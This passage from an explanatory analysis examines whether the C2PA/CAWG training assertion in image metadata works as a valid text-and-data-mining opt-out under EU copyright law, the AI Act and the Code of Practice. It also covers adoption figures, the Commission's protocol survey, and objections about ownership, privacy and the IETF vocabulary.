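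The assertion can't be common, because the C2PA manifests that carry it are so rare. In July 2026 IPTC found a manifest in 15 of 6,845 news images (0.22%). OpenAI had signed six of them, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two. By November the share had risen to 0.54%, or about 40 of the 7,350 images in IPTC's *Metawatch*.

Even if more pictures get manifests, many creators may never add the assertion. Lawenda found that 60% to 95% of a vendor's sites had opt-outs when the vendor switched them on by default, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to do it. Creators also have to tick Adobe's checkbox themselves. Software makers could make the assertion common by writing notAllowed into every file, but it would no longer be evidence of what the creator had decided.

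The lowest estimate comes from Bitkom, which in January 2026 called adoption "statistically non-existent" and put it at fewer than 50 signed images. Bitkom gives no source or method, and it represents technology companies, some of which would have to honour the assertion. The figure is hard to believe as a count of all such files, because if the checkbox in Adobe's app writes the training assertion, one photographer could exceed it by signing a single batch of 50 images.

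## Whether the assertion counts as a legal opt-out in the European Union

When the harbour photographer sets generative training to notAllowed, she has probably opted out under EU copyright law, but she can't count on AI developers to notice. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have promised to follow robots.txt and certain other protocols, but the training assertion doesn't yet qualify. No court seems to have ruled on the assertion itself.

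### What the copyright directive requires

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which advises the EU's Court of Justice, quotes the directive's definition of such mining as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information. Under Article 4(3), the exception does not apply if rightsholders have expressly reserved the use in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means for content on the open web. A developer then needs permission to mine the work.

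An opt-out from Article 4 matters only for uses that Article 4 would otherwise permit, so it matters whether AI training counts as text and data mining. A case brought by Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, against Google over its Gemini chatbot has put that question to the Court of Justice. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar advised on 3 November that the exception generally covers the training of large language models. The same reasoning probably extends to image generators. If so, a developer may train on the harbour picture without asking, unless the photographer has reserved that use.

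Szpunar's advice doesn't bind the judges, although the Court often follows such opinions, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EuGH-Gutachten*. Szpunar also advised the judges not to answer the training questions, because nothing shows that Google trained on Like Company's articles. In July the European Commission had said in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) that the Court would interpret Article 4 in this case. If the judges take Szpunar's advice, they may leave for another case the question of what makes a reservation valid.

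The value notAllowed is clearly an express reservation. Constrained probably counts too, since the photographer permits the use only on terms that the developer hasn't yet accepted. A missing entry reserves nothing. It is less clear whether she can allow data mining in general but refuse one kind of training, though the Commission seems to accept partial reservations. When it surveyed opt-out tools in December 2025, it asked whether each could specify "for which purposes TDM is or is not allowed".

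German courts have considered what "machine-readable" requires in a dispute over a photograph. In 2021 LAION, a non-profit that builds datasets for AI training, downloaded a picture by Robert Kneschke from an agency's website, whose terms of use banned automated programs in ordinary prose. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024 because LAION could rely on a separate exception for scientific research. It suggested in passing that prose might be machine-readable if AI could understand it. The Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal in December 2025 but was stricter, requiring that software be able to process the reservation automatically. Kneschke had not shown that this was possible with the site's terms in 2021. González Otero, in *AI and copyright*, describes the problem as how to turn "machine-readable" into "machine-actionable".

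In October 2024, an Amsterdam court ruled on a publisher's case against a news-aggregation service. It held that a reservation for online content must be machine-readable, such as metadata or tags, according to Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code*.

The training assertion would probably qualify as an opt-out under any of these rulings, because it is metadata with fixed labels and a fixed list of values. A condition in free text is more doubtful, because it is ordinary prose. Article 4(3) does not require a form of reservation to be widely used, and anyone can read the assertion with free tools, so a developer who objected that few crawlers look for it would have a weak argument.

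The research exception on which LAION relied has no opt-out, so a university team that counts boats for a scientific study may mine the harbour picture even if its data mining entry is notAllowed. It is also unclear whether a refusal still applies to a copy that has lost its manifest. The photographer could argue that she reserved the use of her work, not of one file. The developer could reply that a reservation isn't machine-readable if no machine could find it on that copy. The developer's argument seems stronger when nothing in the copy indicates where it came from.

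### What the AI Act and the Code of Practice add

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, to identify and comply with reservations under Article 4(3) of the directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The Commission's AI Office supervises these providers and gained enforcement powers in August 2026. A team that trains a narrow model to find boats does not have this duty under the AI Act, but must still comply with the directive.

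The Code of Practice, which was ready in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show compliance. Its Measure 1.3 contains the promises about opt-outs, and Open Future's *Stakeholder’s consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), a think tank's reply to the Commission's survey, reproduces it in full. When signatories crawl the web, they follow robots.txt. They also comply with other appropriate protocols, whether asset-based or location-based, if a recognised standards organisation has adopted them. A protocol without such backing has to meet all three of the other conditions in this table:

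| Condition in Measure 1.3 | The training assertion in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An international or European standardisation organisation has adopted it | Apparently not met |
| *Or:* it is state of the art and technically implementable | Probably met, since open-source tools can write and read it |
| *and* rightsholders have widely adopted it, considering different cultural sectors | Not met |
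| *and* stakeholders have generally agreed on it in an EU process | Not met |

CAWG's parent body, the Decentralized Identity Foundation, isn't a standardisation organisation in the usual EU sense. The EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation recognises ISO, IEC and ITU as international bodies, and CEN, CENELEC and ETSI as European ones. A recognised body might still adopt the assertion indirectly through JPEG Trust, a formal standards project from the committee behind the JPEG format. Bitkom says that JPEG Trust plans to embed "CAWG-like assertions" in image metadata, but Keller thinks that it could at most carry or reference opt-outs that others define. Even then, signatories could dispute whether a standards body had adopted the training assertion or only allowed it to be included.

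A reservation that fails Measure 1.3 can still be valid, because the Measure's second paragraph preserves the right to reserve text and data mining "in any appropriate manner". If a signatory crawls a site whose robots.txt admits every bot and copies the harbour picture with its manifest intact, it has kept its specific promises about protocols. The photographer could still sue for copyright infringement, and the court would have to apply the directive rather than the Code's conditions about adoption and agreement.

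The promises also cover only crawling by a signatory or on its behalf. If a signatory uses a dataset that someone else crawled, copyright law still applies, including any reservations of rights.

### The Commission's unfinished list

To settle which protocols are "generally agreed", the Commission opened a survey on 1 December 2025. It extended the deadline to 23 January 2026, as CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* reports. The survey covered seven solutions from a study by the EU's intellectual property office:

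- TDMRep
- the training assertion, under the outdated name "C2PA TDM Assertions"
- Spawning's ai.txt
- Spawning's Do Not Train registry
- JPEG Trust
- TDM.ai, which identifies works by their content
- the Open Rights Data Exchange

Few of these were usable by then. Spawning's two tools had disappeared. Keller found that JPEG Trust and the Open Rights Data Exchange did not function as opt-outs, and Open Future reported that nobody had publicly deployed TDM.ai. That left TDMRep and the training assertion. Content Signals and RSL, which Keller considers two of the most consequential recent developments, appeared too late for the study to cover.

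The Commission planned an online information session, a workshop to discuss its draft assessment, a second workshop to reach agreement, and then a published list. It held the first workshop on 2 June 2026. Eight days later, CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, announced a summary report in *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026). CEPIC refers to the report by the survey's title, so it probably summarises the survey answers rather than the workshop discussion. CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We* describes the survey's result as "strong disagreement" but gives no figures.

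The workshop didn't resolve the disagreement. According to the Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI*, participants disagreed "across the board" and the Commission delayed the second workshop. In July the Commission said the process was still under way. No final list seems to have appeared by early December.

The Disruptive Competition Project belongs to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for large technology companies. It complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops and so left AI developers underrepresented. The claim of exclusion is consistent with the survey's list of eligible participants, which included rightsholders' associations but not technology associations. The claim that developers were underrepresented is less convincing, because the Commission automatically invited every AI provider that had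 signed the Code.

Open Future calls the training assertion mature, well documented and, in principle, granular, but considers it insufficient on its own because metadata in individual files works poorly for web pages that change and is easy to strip. That judgement seems fair, though Open Future isn't neutral, since Keller co-edits a competing opt-out vocabulary.

CEPIC wants the Commission to recognise IPTC metadata alongside C2PA, robots.txt and TDMRep. Its members have used IPTC metadata for more than twenty years, so recognition would spare them a costly change. IPTC has an interest in several of the candidates because it has its own Data Mining property and helped create both C2PA and TDMRep.

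### Does the signer own the picture?

Article 4(3) gives the right to opt out to rightsholders, and whoever signs a file may not be one. Bitkom objects that a signature confirms who signed but not whether that person owns the rights, which is especially hard to establish for a collage. The Disruptive Competition Project makes the same objection and gives the example of a photo agency that owns the copyright in a picture signed by a camera.

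Critics are right that the signature doesn't prove ownership, but robots.txt has the same weakness because, as Keller points out, site owners often don't hold the rights to what they publish. If a valid opt-out required proof of ownership, robots.txt would fail too. The Disruptive Competition Project nevertheless recommends robots.txt as the only solution mature enough to express opt-outs.

Proof of ownership also matters less for refusals than for permissions. As with broken manifests, a developer can accept a refusal from anyone and lose only one picture, and can demand better evidence before relying on a permission.

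The objection that copyright can change hands is harder to answer. If the photographer sells her copyright to an agency that wants to license the picture for training, copies already in circulation will still carry her refusal. The agency can quickly update robots.txt on its own site, but it can't recall every old file. An address in the assertion's text field helps only if she originally chose "constrained".

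The critics' other main objection is about privacy. Bitkom warns that mandatory signing could force creators to link personal identifiers to their works. The Disruptive Competition Project says that CAWG's approach attaches "personal identity data directly to digital assets", and that C2PA left identity out because human rights groups feared for journalists, whistleblowers and dissidents.

This is wrong as a description of the specification, because the identity assertion is optional. The human rights groups also do not appear in C2PA's version history. But the concern has some basis in practice, since Adobe's app requires some form of identity.

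The two objections also conflict. The more evidence of ownership a developer demands, the more personal information the creator has to reveal, so a rule that ignored anonymous refusals would create the danger that the critics describe. Leaving identity optional avoids this, but it allows some refusals from people who don't own the picture.

### Four uses and two categories

The Disruptive Competition Project would rather the Commission waited for the IETF, whose AI Preferences Working Group is developing a common vocabulary for opt-outs. Its members have struggled to agree on one. After two contentious meetings in Zurich and Montreal, the chairs cut the draft to two categories at the end of 2025, and Keller says that neither reflects a settled consensus. They match CAWG's entries badly:

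| CAWG entry | Nearest category in the IETF draft at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Data mining | None, although an earlier draft had a broad category based on the EU definition |
| AI inference | None |
| AI training | None |
| Generative AI training | Foundation model training, which is similar but not identical |
| No entry | "Traditional search" |

A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. It doesn't have to generate anything, and a small generator trained only on harbour pictures might not count as one. The photographer could use the IETF draft to allow search engines, which CAWG has no entry for, but she couldn't use it to offer a licence for boat detectors.

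Publishers wanted a category for inference so that they could refuse AI summaries that replace their articles. AI developers opposed it, and public-interest groups worried that it would give content owners more control than copyright does. Some participants also feared that the EU would turn a voluntary standard into law, because the Code refers to future versions of robots.txt. Keller replies that this wording doesn't cover the vocabulary, because the vocabulary isn't a version of robots.txt.

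The Disruptive Competition Project still called the IETF's work on the vocabulary ongoing after the June workshop. Even a finished vocabulary would not replace the training assertion, because it would define the terms without specifying how to attach them to content. CAWG could adopt the IETF's terms in a later version, and toolmakers could already put them into custom entries. Keller recommends keeping the two separate, with a shared vocabulary and several ways to attach it.

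Bitkom says that CAWG's categories go beyond what the AI Act requires for general-purpose models. This objection is weak for data mining and the two kinds of training. The Act refers to reservations under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, which can cover all text and data mining, including the training of a specialised model such as a boat detector. Extra entries in an assertion don't invalidate the ones that the law recognises.

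Bitkom has a better case on inference. Captioning the harbour picture arguably fits the directive's definition, because software analyses the picture to generate information about it. Copying its style into a new picture fits much less naturally. If a use falls outside Article 4, opting out of Article 4 has no effect on it. But if the use involves copying a protected work, the developer still needs permission or another exception, regardless of the entry.

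Szpunar's advice on chatbots supports the same conclusion, though it concerns the separate right of press publishers. In his view, when a chatbot retrieves an article to answer a question, infringement of the reproduction right depends on whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall, and on whether the answer recognisably reuses the article's wording. A notAllowed entry for inference does not block anyone, so it would be hard to present as a technical barrier like a paywall.

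He also rejected the argument that publishers consent to chatbots by leaving their sites open. Schrepel (2026) reports in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that one of his reasons is that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so blocking them in robots.txt may affect how a site appears in search results. A photographer who wants buyers to find her pictures but doesn't want a chatbot to use them would face the same problem. A signal that separates uses would suit her better, provided that it had an entry for search and Google read it.

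### A registry and a possible change in the law

The Commission has also studied a registry in which rightsholders could record their opt-outs under a work's fingerprint, so that an opt-out could still be found if a file lost its manifest. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* describes the idea as a complement to existing methods, with the choice left to rightsholders.

Pinsent Masons reports that the registry would not "adjudicate ownership", so it would not settle who owns the picture, and the critics' main objection to the training assertion would apply to it too. The registry also would not offer a marketplace for licences, so the photographer would still need another way to present her terms for boat detectors.

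The law behind the opt-out may also change. The European Parliament said in March 2026 that existing rules were insufficient for generative AI, and the Commission is preparing a review of the directive that will include the text and data mining exceptions. Agence Europe's *European Commission explores targeted changes to EU rules* reports that from 13 May to 25 June the Commission also collected views on targeted changes to copyright. Open Future's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* found that professional interest groups dominated the responses and very few came from individual citizens. Photographers who work alone and would have to fill in the assertion themselves may therefore have had little say.
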